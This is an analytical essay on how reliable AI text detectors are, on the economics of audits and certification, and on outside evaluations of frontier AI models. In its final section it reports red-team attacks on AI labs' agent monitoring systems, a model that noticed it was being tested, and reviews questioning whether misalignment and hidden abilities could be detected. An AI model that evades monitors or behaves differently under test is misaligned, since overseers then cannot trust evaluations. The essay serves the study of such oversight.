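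To find out why detectors struggle with new models, Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors on rewrites by a company's earlier AI models only, then tested them on rewrites by its next model. They set each detector to flag 1% of human abstracts. In 18 of 20 cases, the detector caught at least 85% of the rewrites. But it caught only 26.6% of those by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, the two models whose vocabulary had shifted most from their predecessors'. A detector can therefore work well through several releases and then fail on the next one.

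Retraining helps, but it involves a trade-off between catching AI text and wrongly flagging human writing. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 specialised detectors side by side, one for each AI model. Together, the detectors caught nearly all the AI text but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models wrongly flagged only 0.8% but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. The University of Kentucky warns its teachers that a detector's effectiveness can change within a semester.

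A detector that misses most AI-written texts can still be right about nearly all the texts it flags. Suppose Muse-Glimmer wrote 20% of a journal's submissions and humans wrote the rest, and Pangram made errors at the rates that Nakajima and Mizuno measured. Pangram would catch only a fifth of the AI-written submissions, but more than 99% of its flags would be correct, so the journal would rarely accuse an innocent author.

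Tests disagree on how well detectors handle "humanizers", programs that reword AI text to get it past detectors. Jabarian and Imas put their AI texts through one called StealthGPT. GPTZero then missed between 26% and 77% of them, depending on the AI model and the type of text. Originality.ai missed between 2% and 21%, and Pangram never missed more than 5%. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), by contrast, reports that Pangram's high scores for AI-written texts largely disappeared after humanizing. The choice of humanizer may explain the difference, since a detector trained on one program's output can still miss text reworded by another.

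### How one product gets several error rates

Originality.ai's results differed sharply between two tests. The Chicago test, using a 0.5 threshold, found that it wrongly flagged 0.1% of human texts and missed up to 37% of AI texts. A year later, Epoch AI used the product's default verdict and found 4% false positives and almost no misses on plainly prompted text. A buyer who had read only one of the studies would have expected the wrong kind of error. A lower threshold would produce this shift from misses to false positives, but the company may also have changed its model, and Epoch AI's contemporary short stories are quite unlike the old novels in the Chicago test.

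What counts as a flag matters just as much. Pangram and GPTZero can label a text "mixed", meaning partly human and partly AI. When Isley and colleagues counted "mixed" as a flag, the share of pre-ChatGPT applicants whom Pangram wrongly flagged rose from 0.3% to between 6% and 12%, depending on the year. A university that opens an inquiry for every "mixed" result should expect many more false accusations than the advertised rate suggests.

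Stray text around an essay can change a detector's verdict. Isley and colleagues removed headers and printed essay questions from their files before the main analysis. This changed the label of 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to not AI. A teacher who uploads files without this cleaning may get different results from the study's.

Length matters too. On human-written restaurant reviews of under 50 words, Pangram's false positive rate in the Chicago test was 2.5% and GPTZero's 3.3%.

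Human editing also changes detectors' scores, though not always in the same direction. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 free research detectors on 135,389 documents by non-native writers, each in two versions, before and after professional editing. Because both versions had the same author and content, the study could separate the effect of style from differences between groups of writers, which Liang and colleagues could not do. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, editing cut the false positive rate of one detector, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised that of another, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25.2% to 31.6%.

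This test also produced the widest spread in false positives, from 0% to 100% on the same unedited manuscripts. Some of that spread is an artefact of the method, because Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5, a threshold that suits some detectors and works badly for others. They also included no AI-written texts, so a detector that never flagged anything would have scored perfectly. Binoculars, which wrongly flagged almost nothing here, missed more than two-thirds of the AI rewrites in Nakajima and Mizuno's test. Park and colleagues tested no commercial products, so their 100% figure is not evidence about the detectors schools were buying.

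Even good detectors disagree on real-world articles whose true origin is unknown. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used GPTZero to check 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the AI-labelled articles human, but disagreed with Pangram on only 10 of the 500 human-labelled articles. Either Pangram mislabelled some human writing as AI or GPTZero missed a lot of AI writing. Pangram's record on human texts makes the second explanation more likely, but this comparison cannot confirm it.

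People may also disagree about whether a correct flag is a reason to act. In 2026 a track of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, rejected 178 papers without review, about 18% of its submissions, because Pangram classified them as fully AI-generated. In a statistics blog post, *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, Jessica (2026) points out that some of those authors may have had their own ideas and used AI only for the wording. If 40% of authors let AI do most of the thinking and writing, and 20% use it to write up their own ideas, a perfect detector would flag both groups, and a third of the flagged papers would contain the author's own ideas. The conference had asked for papers "substantially written by human authors", so it could reasonably reject both groups, but a journal that cares only about ideas could not rely on the flag in the same way.

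### What the reviews add

A review in *Discover Education* in October 2026 covered 90 studies from 2020 to 2026. According to MercoPress' *New Research Raises Questions About the Accuracy of AI Detection Tools* (2026), it found false positives, problems with language differences and results that varied considerably between detectors. These findings are consistent with the individual tests. But because the review goes back to 2020, it includes many detectors that have since been replaced or withdrawn, so it is a better guide to the field's history than to current products.

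MercoPress also describes a test from February 2026 in which Originality.ai correctly classified 69% of 192 texts and Turnitin 61%. Both products struggled with the texts that combined human and AI writing. Students produce such mixed texts when they get help from AI with part of an essay, but tests like the Chicago one include only purely human and purely AI texts. A committee at Boise State University reviewed the evidence that month and, in *AI Detection Tools in Higher Education* (2026), advised against adopting any detectors.

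### How many texts a claim needs

Several of these tests found no false positives, and *Synthetic Sources?* reports a "zero false positive rate" from its 200 texts. But a detector can easily make no errors on 200 texts and still make one in the next hundred. The calculation that showed how many old essays a university would need also shows that if a detector makes no errors on *n* human texts, its false positive rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the 95% upper limit.

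| Test | Human texts | Wrong flags | Upper limit on the false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues' essays, had there been no errors | 91 | 0 | 3.3% |
| Student assignments cited by Do | 160 | 0 | 1.9% |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 | 0 | 1.5% |
| Epoch AI, for Pangram and GPTZero | 495 | 0 | 0.6% |
| Jabarian and Imas, for Pangram at 0.5 | 1,992 | 0 | 0.15% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno, for Pangram | 5,000 | 1 | 0.11% |

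Nakajima and Mizuno calculated the last figure, allowing for the one error. Epoch AI's limit should be higher than 0.6%, because its 495 passages came from only 99 people, and a detector that misclassifies one passage by a writer may well misclassify another by the same writer.

Testing 91 essays was enough to show that the detectors of 2023 were bad, but it could not have shown that any detector's error rate was below about 3.3%. Supporting Pangram's claim of one error in 10,000 texts would take 30,000 texts without an error, and none of these tests comes near that number. Nakajima and Mizuno's result is consistent with Pangram's claim, but also with an error rate ten times as high.

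Even a detector whose true error rate is exactly one in 10,000 would usually fail this standard, because it would make three errors on average in 30,000 texts and have only a 5% chance of making none. For a detector to pass reliably, its error rate would have to be much lower than advertised, or the tester would need a much larger sample.

It is harder to find 30,000 texts that people certainly wrote and that resemble what the buyer's own students or authors submit than to pay for testing them. Jabarian and Imas paid an average of about 2.3 cents per text for Pangram, so 30,000 texts would cost around $700. Vendors have samples of that size. Copyleaks used over 74,000 student essays, and Turnitin used 800,000 old papers. Outside researchers are more independent but have far fewer texts.

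### How independent were the testers?

None of the researchers behind these tests seems to have worked for a detector vendor, but several had some connection to the business. Isley and colleagues received free access to GPTZero's software and thank Alex Adam, who co-wrote GPTZero's own benchmark page, for helpful conversations. They used GPTZero for their main results even though Pangram had produced fewer false positives on the old essays. However, they repeated the analysis with Pangram and published both sets of error rates, so readers can check that the choice made little difference. Wordvice, which sells English editing, supplied the documents for Park and colleagues' study and employs one of its three authors. Jabarian and Imas were funded by their university and a Google research programme, and declare no conflicts of interest. Do, who warns universities about detectors, runs an education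 technology company.

Access also affected the results. Turnitin, which almost certainly has more university customers than any other vendor, is missing from the Chicago, Epoch AI, and Nakajima and Mizuno tests. Mike Perkins, a researcher at British University Vietnam, tested it and told NPR that Turnitin, GPTZero and Copyleaks all sometimes flagged human writing as AI and sometimes missed AI writing. Epoch AI had to upload passages through Originality.ai's website because its subscription did not include automated access. Nakajima and Mizuno left out Anthropic's Claude models because of the company's requirements for using their output, so their study does not show how well Pangram catches text from some of the most popular AI models.

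Outsiders disagree about how the products work. Epoch AI says GPTZero relies on perplexity, while *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes it as a neural network trained on human and AI texts. Vendors also keep their default thresholds secret and can change their models at any time. Pangram retired the version that Nakajima and Mizuno tested on 30 September 2026, before they had published. Jabarian and Imas would like routine public audits, similar to the stress tests regulators run on banks.

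### What a buyer could learn from published results

Independent tests could have helped buyers tell good detectors from bad ones, but buyers often learned of the results from vendors. GPTZero published its rerun of one such test under the headline "GPTZero Tops Accuracy on Chicago Booth Benchmark in 2026". A hurried reader could easily think the Chicago researchers had reached this conclusion, but they ranked Pangram first in their own paper. GPTZero links to the predictions behind its figures, which is more than many vendors do, but a school would need someone with the time and skill to check them.

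A higher price didn't mean a better detector either. In the Chicago test, Pangram cost less than half as much per text as GPTZero and a little over half as much as Originality.ai. Jabarian said on a Chicago Booth Review podcast, *Can You Catch AI-Written Reviews?*, that detector websites all claim 99% success and that "you have no way to know it" without running a benchmark.

Some websites test and rank detectors for buyers. Poignant Guide's *AI Detector Accuracy Benchmark 2026* (2026) describes its testing as independent and discloses a referral link to Walter, the detector it ranks first. Walter earned that rank by classifying all 24 samples correctly, 12 of them written by people. A detector that wrongly flags a fifth of human writing would still have about a 7% chance of getting all 12 of those right.

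## Why does competition not drive out unreliable assurance?

In most markets, a seller loses customers if its product is worse than its rivals' and no cheaper. The market for AI detectors has not followed this pattern closely. Pangram did best in the Chicago test and cost the least, but its rivals stayed in business. Economists have studied this kind of market since 1970, mostly through the examples of used cars, doctors and credit ratings.

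### The market for lemons

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, asked why a car loses so much of its price as soon as it leaves the showroom. He argued that the owner soon learns whether the car is good or a "lemon" (a bad one), while a buyer cannot tell. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price, which is too low for the owners of good cars, so those owners keep their cars. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which awards the Nobel prize in economics, considered the paper probably the most important single work on the economics of information.

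Poor audits can drive good ones out of a market when buyers cannot tell them apart. Suppose half the providers do good audits, each worth 100 to the buyer and costing the provider 70. The other half do poor audits, worth 20 and costing 10. Buyers expect an audit to be worth 60 on average, so they will pay at most 60. Good providers would lose 10 on every audit at that price, so they leave. Buyers then realise that only poor providers remain and offer no more than 20.

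With 50 providers of each kind, each doing one audit, the market could have produced gains of 50 × 30 plus 50 × 10, or 2,000. Once the good providers have left, only 500 remains. Akerlof counts this lost business as part of the cost of dishonesty, in addition to what the cheated buyers lose.

The good providers stay if they make up more than 62.5% of all providers. If a share *g* of providers is good, buyers will pay up to 100*g* + 20(1 − *g*), which is more than 70 above that threshold. But the poor providers stay too, and collect more than 70 for work worth 20. Competition therefore fails to remove the poor providers whether or not the good ones leave.

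Akerlof also showed that a market can vanish. In his example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a buyer values any car at 1.5 times what its owner does. At a price *p*, only owners whose cars have a quality below *p* will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. A car of that quality is worth only three-quarters of *p* to a buyer, so buyers won't pay *p*. This is true at every price, so no cars sell, even though each is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

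AI detectors fit only part of this theory. Software costs little to run once it is built, so an accurate vendor can survive at the same price as an inaccurate one. The greater danger is probably that vendors will invest too little in accuracy. Akerlof pointed out that when buyers judge a whole group by its average, most of the reward for good quality goes to the group, so each seller has less reason to improve.

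He also noticed that people who can recognise quality and vouch for it can make a good living in such a market. Assurance providers do this work. But a hospital that hires a laboratory because it cannot judge a scan-reading program may not be able to judge the laboratory either.

### When experience does not teach the buyer

The buyer of a used car finds out within a few months whether it is a lemon. Economists call such products experience goods, and Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter give wine as an example in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the category of credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them.

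Repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (2001) points out that brakes work just as well after a premature replacement as after a necessary repair. Bad results can mislead too, since a tooth that was healthy at the last check-up may start to hurt. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) observes that customers therefore keep worrying after the repair and the bill.

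An audit of an AI system is similar. Suppose one in five of the systems that companies send for audit has a serious fault, and a faulty system causes a visible incident in one year out of ten. A careless auditor who passes everything will have incidents at 2% of its clients each year, while a perfect auditor will have none. A client with a clean report and a year without incidents has learned almost nothing about its auditor, because 98% of the careless auditor's clients have the same experience. Somebody would have to watch about 150 of those clients for a year to have a 95% chance of seeing even one incident. That incident would not prove carelessness, because careful auditors surely miss some faults too.

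Detectors are credence goods in everyday use too, although a school can check one against old essays.

### Shopping for a favourable result

A company that pays for its own audit may prefer a good result to a correct one. Economists have studied this problem most closely in credit ratings, where the borrower usually pays an agency to rate how safe its bond is.

Ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest. The economists Skreta and Veldkamp assume that agencies' estimates are right on average and that issuers can choose which ones to publish. Suppose a bond is really worth 100 and each agency is equally likely to estimate 90 or 110. An issuer who gets two independent estimates and publishes the higher will publish 110 three times out of four, for an average of 105. With three agencies, the average rises to 107.5. If the bond were simpler and the estimates were 98 or 102, the higher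 of two would average only 101.

Shopping for a favorable assessment does more damage when the product is hard to assess and when there are more assessors to choose from. Skreta and Veldkamp use the first point to explain the timing of the ratings failures that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, and upgrades had been more common than downgrades until shortly before the crisis. In their view, the securities had since become complex enough to make shopping worthwhile.

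*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models rating agencies that may also lie. The agency sets a fee, studies the investment and shows the issuer a proposed rating. The issuer then decides whether to pay for publication, and the agency earns nothing if the issuer refuses. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that real agencies typically worked on the same terms. In the model, some investors see through an inflated rating but others believe it, so the issuer can sell the investment for more. The agency's only reason to be honest is that it will lose business if an investment it rated highly defaults.

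Suppose a good rating earns the agency $1 million, a bad one earns it nothing, and a public failure would cost it $20 million in later business. Inflating the rating then pays whenever the chance of a public failure is below 5%. Bolton and colleagues conclude that agencies inflate most in boom times, when more investors are trusting and fewer investments fail. They also expect agencies to inflate ratings more for issuers who bring them a lot of business, and cite research which found that agencies rated large issuers of complex securities more favourably.

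A second rating agency can give investors another opinion, but it also lets the issuer buy only the more favourable rating. Bolton and colleagues find that two competing agencies often serve the market worse than one, and that in a two-period version of the model they always do. *Credit Rating and Competition* (Camanho, Deb and Liu, 2010) likewise finds that competing agencies are more prone to inflate ratings than a monopoly. Some evidence from real ratings supports this. *Reputation and competition*, by Becker and Milbourn, finds that the quality of corporate bond ratings fell as Fitch, the smallest of the three large agencies, became a stronger competitor, though other things may also have changed in those years.

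In an earlier model by Bolton and colleagues, however, competition makes banks more honest when they advise customers about the banks' own products. A bank gains by showing how its product differs from a rival's, whereas an issuer can publish two favourable ratings side by side.

They also examine a 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the three big agencies, under which issuers pay before they see the rating. In the model, this removes the agency's reason to inflate, but an issuer can still hide a rating it dislikes. Preventing that requires publishing every rating an issuer commissions. Upfront payment also gives the agency less reason to do careful work, because it gets its fee anyway, so somebody may need to oversee its methods.

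### What a certifier chooses to reveal

Even an honest certifier may tell buyers very little. In *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) showed that in some markets a monopoly certifier makes the most profit by revealing only whether a product meets a minimum standard.

In the extreme case, a certificate gives buyers no information but still makes money for the certifier. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) describes how this can happen. In a simplified version, product values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and only the sellers know what each product is worth. The certifier offers the same certificate to anyone who pays 49. Buyers assume that a product without one is worth nothing, so every seller pays. Because every product is certified, buyers can't use the certificate to tell them apart, and they value each one at the average, 50. The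 certifier collects 49 of that 50.

Celik and Strausz themselves study products that even the seller does not fully understand. A certifier can uncover what sellers already know, for instance by watching which certificate they choose, or it can run tests that produce new information. Celik and Strausz find that a monopoly certifier fully reveals what sellers know but limits new testing, even when testing costs nothing. Sellers who expect to do well gain most from an informative test. If the certifier offers such a test to weaker sellers at a price they will accept, stronger sellers will want the same deal, so the certifier has to charge the stronger sellers less than it otherwise could.

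AI products often need new testing. Workado had not tested its detector, so a certifier that relied only on what the company knew would have learned nothing about how often the detector was right on blog posts.

Pass/fail labels also suit the companies being tested. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) concludes that pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide. *Coarse Grades* gives the example of Underwriters Laboratory, an American product-safety certifier that typically keeps exact test results confidential. America's voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance has met a standard for low energy use, whereas the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its expected energy use and cost. A buyer who sees only a pass cannot tell a product that barely passed from one that did much better.

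A reasonable argument for letting sellers pay for certification is that when a seller could have bought it and did not, buyers can infer that the seller has something to hide (Stahl and Strausz 2017). If buyers pay instead, they learn nothing from the fact that a product is uncertified. But the inference works only if buyers trust the certifier and certificates are common. Buyers have little reason to suspect a detector vendor without an independent certificate today, because most of its rivals lack one too.

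Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. This result differs from the work on credit ratings largely because Lizzeri's certifiers commit in advance to a disclosure rule and keep to it. The rating agencies in Bolton and colleagues' model make no such commitment, and some investors believe whatever they publish.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

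The best evidence that auditors' incentives change what they report comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which was run with the state's pollution regulator over two years. The law already required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator. On paper, a factory could not keep the same audit firm for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

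Even so, factories, auditors and regulators all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, though a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. About half carried on as before. For the other half, Duflo and colleagues made four changes:

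- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to a random 20% of sites, usually within a couple of weeks, and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

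Late in the second year, engineers also re-measured pollution at some of the factories that had carried on as before, so Duflo and colleagues could compare the auditors' honesty in the two groups.

| | Factory hires the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants: readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Particulates in air: auditors' readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
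| Particulates in air: engineers' readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors had reported only 7% of factories as over the limit for particulates, while the engineers found 59%. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but the auditors' readings still bunched below the limit more than the engineers' did.

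Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and they reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the result.

About six months after the last audits, average emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system than in the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. The dirtiest factories made the cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The size of the average reduction depends on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimate dropped to 0.11.

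The experiment tested the changes as a package, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the improvement. Separate, weaker evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus and re-checking helped. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when the bonus began, and auditors in the old system became more accurate after engineers had re-measured one of their clients. Higher pay alone probably did little, since firms with the extra income did not become equally honest at their other clients. The experiment did not separately test random assignment or the central pool, so it does not show that changing who pays would be enough.

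The benefits may also fade. Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might eventually collude with the auditors. Pollution readings are also easier to re-check than an audit of how a company manages AI, because a second team can put the same instruments in the same chimney ten days later.

### Who pays for credit ratings

Evidence from credit ratings bears more directly on the effect of who pays, but it comes from comparisons rather than experiments. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia (2011) of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between the two ratings was wider when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. A difference in the agencies' methods alone would not obviously explain this pattern. However, neither agency changed how it charged, and companies that bring in more business may differ in other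 ways that affect their ratings.

Another study they cite, by Griffin and Tang (2011), compared two teams within a single rating agency. The team that monitored existing ratings of complex securities made more accurate judgements than the business-oriented team that issued them, and the difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. The agency apparently had staff who could produce better ratings, but the market saw the business-oriented team's ratings.

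### When reputation and liability work

Credit-rating executives often answer such criticism by saying that their business depends on their reputation. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) gives the classic economic version of this argument. A seller that earns a profit on every sale will keep its promises, even if no court can enforce them, as long as future sales are worth more to it than the gain from cheating once.

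The argument works well when customers discover bad work. In the earlier example, a provider with a good name could charge 100 for an audit that costs 70, earning 30. Doing a poor audit instead saves 60. If customers always find out and leave, cheating costs the provider all its future profit, so it will stay honest if it expects more than two further jobs. But if customers discover only one poor audit in fifty, it will stay honest only if it expects more than 3,000 in future profit, which would take more than a hundred jobs.

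Some failures of AI assurance come to light quickly. If a tester reports that a chatbot will not give away customers' personal data, and a user posts instructions the next week for making it do so, anyone can repeat the attack and see who issued the report. But if a recruitment tool turns down slightly too many qualified women, each applicant sees only her own rejection, and an auditor who missed the bias may never hear of it.

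A provider's incentives also depend on whose good opinion it needs. Duflo and colleagues point out that when factories choose their auditors, an audit firm can gain by becoming known for leniency. The regulator may value accuracy, but the firm gets its work from the factories. Even in Gujarat, though, they found some signs that auditors known for accurate reporting could charge more.

A large, established firm has more to lose than a small one. But Moody's, one of the three big rating agencies, tripled its profits between 2002 and 2006, just before many of the securities that agencies had rated highly collapsed in value. The market can punish an auditor severely, as it did when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed along with its client Enron, but in that case only after investors had lost their money.

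Legal liability has much the same limits. A guarantee, one of Akerlof's remedies, moves the risk of poor quality from the buyer to the seller. In the audit example, a poor provider who passes as a good one makes 90 on each sale. If poor work were always discovered, a promise to pay the buyer slightly more than 90 would make the deception unprofitable. If it were discovered one time in fifty, the promised payment would have to exceed 4,500, or 45 times the price of the audit, and few small firms could credibly promise that much.

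Someone also has to be able to bring a claim. A school that buys a detector has a contract with the vendor, but a student wrongly accused because of the detector does not. A regulator needs evidence, as the FTC had in the Workado case. Gujarat's regulator had the power to strike off dishonest auditors throughout the years when 29% of readings were false, but without a second set of measurements it had little way of knowing which ones were dishonest.

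## Are model evaluations and audits open to the same failure?

Like AI detectors, some other AI products are sold on error rates that buyers cannot check. In September 2024 the attorney general of Texas announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises hospital patients' condition and treatment for medical staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals, at least four of which were giving the company patient data.

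A hospital can check an AI tool's output more easily than a school can, because a doctor can compare a summary with the patient's records. But everyday use is not enough to establish a rate that low. By the calculation used for detectors, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 checked summaries with no severe hallucinations to support its claim. Someone would also have had to decide which hallucinations counted as severe.

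Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. For five years it must explain what any metric in its advertising means and how the metric was calculated, or hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising in line with the auditor's findings. The FTC took similar action against Workado a year later. Texas has since passed a general AI law, in force from January 2026, that lets the attorney general demand a company's performance metrics and its system's known limitations after receiving a complaint. The law helps the state investigate but gives hospitals no right to see the test data.

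Texas offered Pieces the alternative of hiring an auditor, which helps only if hospitals can rely on the auditor. The makers of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, already let a few outsiders examine those models, so there is some evidence of how well outside examination works.

### What outside evaluators get to see

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit, tests how well AI agents carry out long tasks on their own and whether they could do serious harm. Apollo Research, which started in Britain, tests mainly for deception. Both need the developer's agreement to see anything that isn't public.

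*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025. Most evaluators could only send a model inputs and read its answers, as ordinary users can. A few, mainly government institutes, had also seen internal documents or a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Evaluators paid much more attention to models than to how companies manage risk, and they usually worked under one-off confidential contracts. When developers released a model, they sometimes mentioned outside testers without naming them or describing their methods.

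Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, from level one, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company says, to level four, where the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They place the best current work at level one, recommend level two for the leading developers, and consider levels three and four not yet feasible. Several of them work for METR, Apollo or other organisations that would get more work if companies took this advice, but they also know the current arrangements at first hand.

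Evaluators often have little time. Anthropic reported in the technical document for its Claude Opus 4.6 model that Apollo received an early version on 24 January 2026, twelve days before release. Apollo saw no gross misbehaviour in its preliminary tests, but the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo thought the results would be weak evidence either way. Better experiments would have taken too long, so Apollo gave no formal assessment.

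METR has had longer for some of its work. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In the autumn, METR and another research group spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and also found new weaknesses. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a single month. The four companies let METR test internal models, read the models' chains of thought and look at private evidence about how well the companies control their agents.

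Publication terms vary by project. For the four-company report, participants could decide which of their private evidence became public, but METR says they had no editorial control. A company could also withdraw without public disclosure, according to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), an automated summary of the project. If that is right, readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew, just as investors never see bond ratings an issuer decides not to publish.

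Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some safety information would help malicious users or competitors, so the company prefers to show it to evaluators and have them publish reasoned conclusions. Each outsider with access also adds to the risk of a leak. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models, though it believes they got nothing sensitive.

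Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. She works with METR and accepts that outsiders must trust it not to lie, but she does not want them to have to trust its scientific judgement as well. If evaluators publish only a verdict, she argues, nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company. In her own example, METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. It published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code, so a careful reader could judge the reasoning but could not rerun the analysis.

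Cotra also doubts that there is much to audit yet, because she thinks companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. An assurance engagement needs criteria, and the parties have not agreed on any for these claims.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it argues how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. METR has reviewed parts of them five times:

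| Review | Subject | What METR had to go on | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Drafts, internal material, written answers, staff interviews | Risk very low, with doubts about the argument |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other private evidence | Risk very low, but Anthropic's assessment had missed some misbehaviour |
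| May 2026 | AI that automates research, up to Opus 4.6 | Report and other private material | Risk very low, but Anthropic's evidence inadequate |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment in the models of July 2026 | Internal version of the report only | Risk probably low, but Anthropic's case far from adequate |
| 5 November 2026 | AI that automates research, models of July 2026 | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Risk low, but a warning threshold plausibly crossed |

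The review of 20 October concerns misalignment, a model's pursuit of ends its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, spends more than 60 pages on the subject and bases its case on eight claims. Among them are that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can hide, that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment. Anthropic raised its overall risk rating from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it did so because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, but maintained that its arguments probably still supported the earlier rating. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, with access to internal messages, documents and code, but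 this is still first-party assessment in ISO/IEC's terms.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* is the outside review that Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did for METR. They call it "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or stopped its publication, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic commented but kept all their conclusions.

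The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But they thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to its training of the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

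METR's reason for agreeing that risk is low matters as much as the agreement itself. If good safeguards kept the risk low, the conclusion might still hold for the next model, provided that Anthropic kept the safeguards. But if the risk is low because the models are limited, the conclusion weakens as the models improve. A reader who saw only "METR agrees that risk is low" would not know which reason applied.

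Someone who read only Anthropic's public report would have overestimated its monitoring, but METR's review, which drew on the withheld examples, corrects that. The public cannot examine those examples, so it has to trust METR's interpretation of them and its judgement of how serious they were. A more lenient reviewer could have read the same examples and left them out, and no outsider would have noticed. Private evidence can improve an assessor's judgement, but the public then depends on the assessor's honesty and skill much as it depended on the company's.

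More access has not made the public record fuller. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the arrangement that began in October, under which METR's staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and Anthropic can still require some redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed three weeks later. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list in general terms what it could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so readers could not see the material on which experts might disagree.

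On the same day, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic meant as an early warning.

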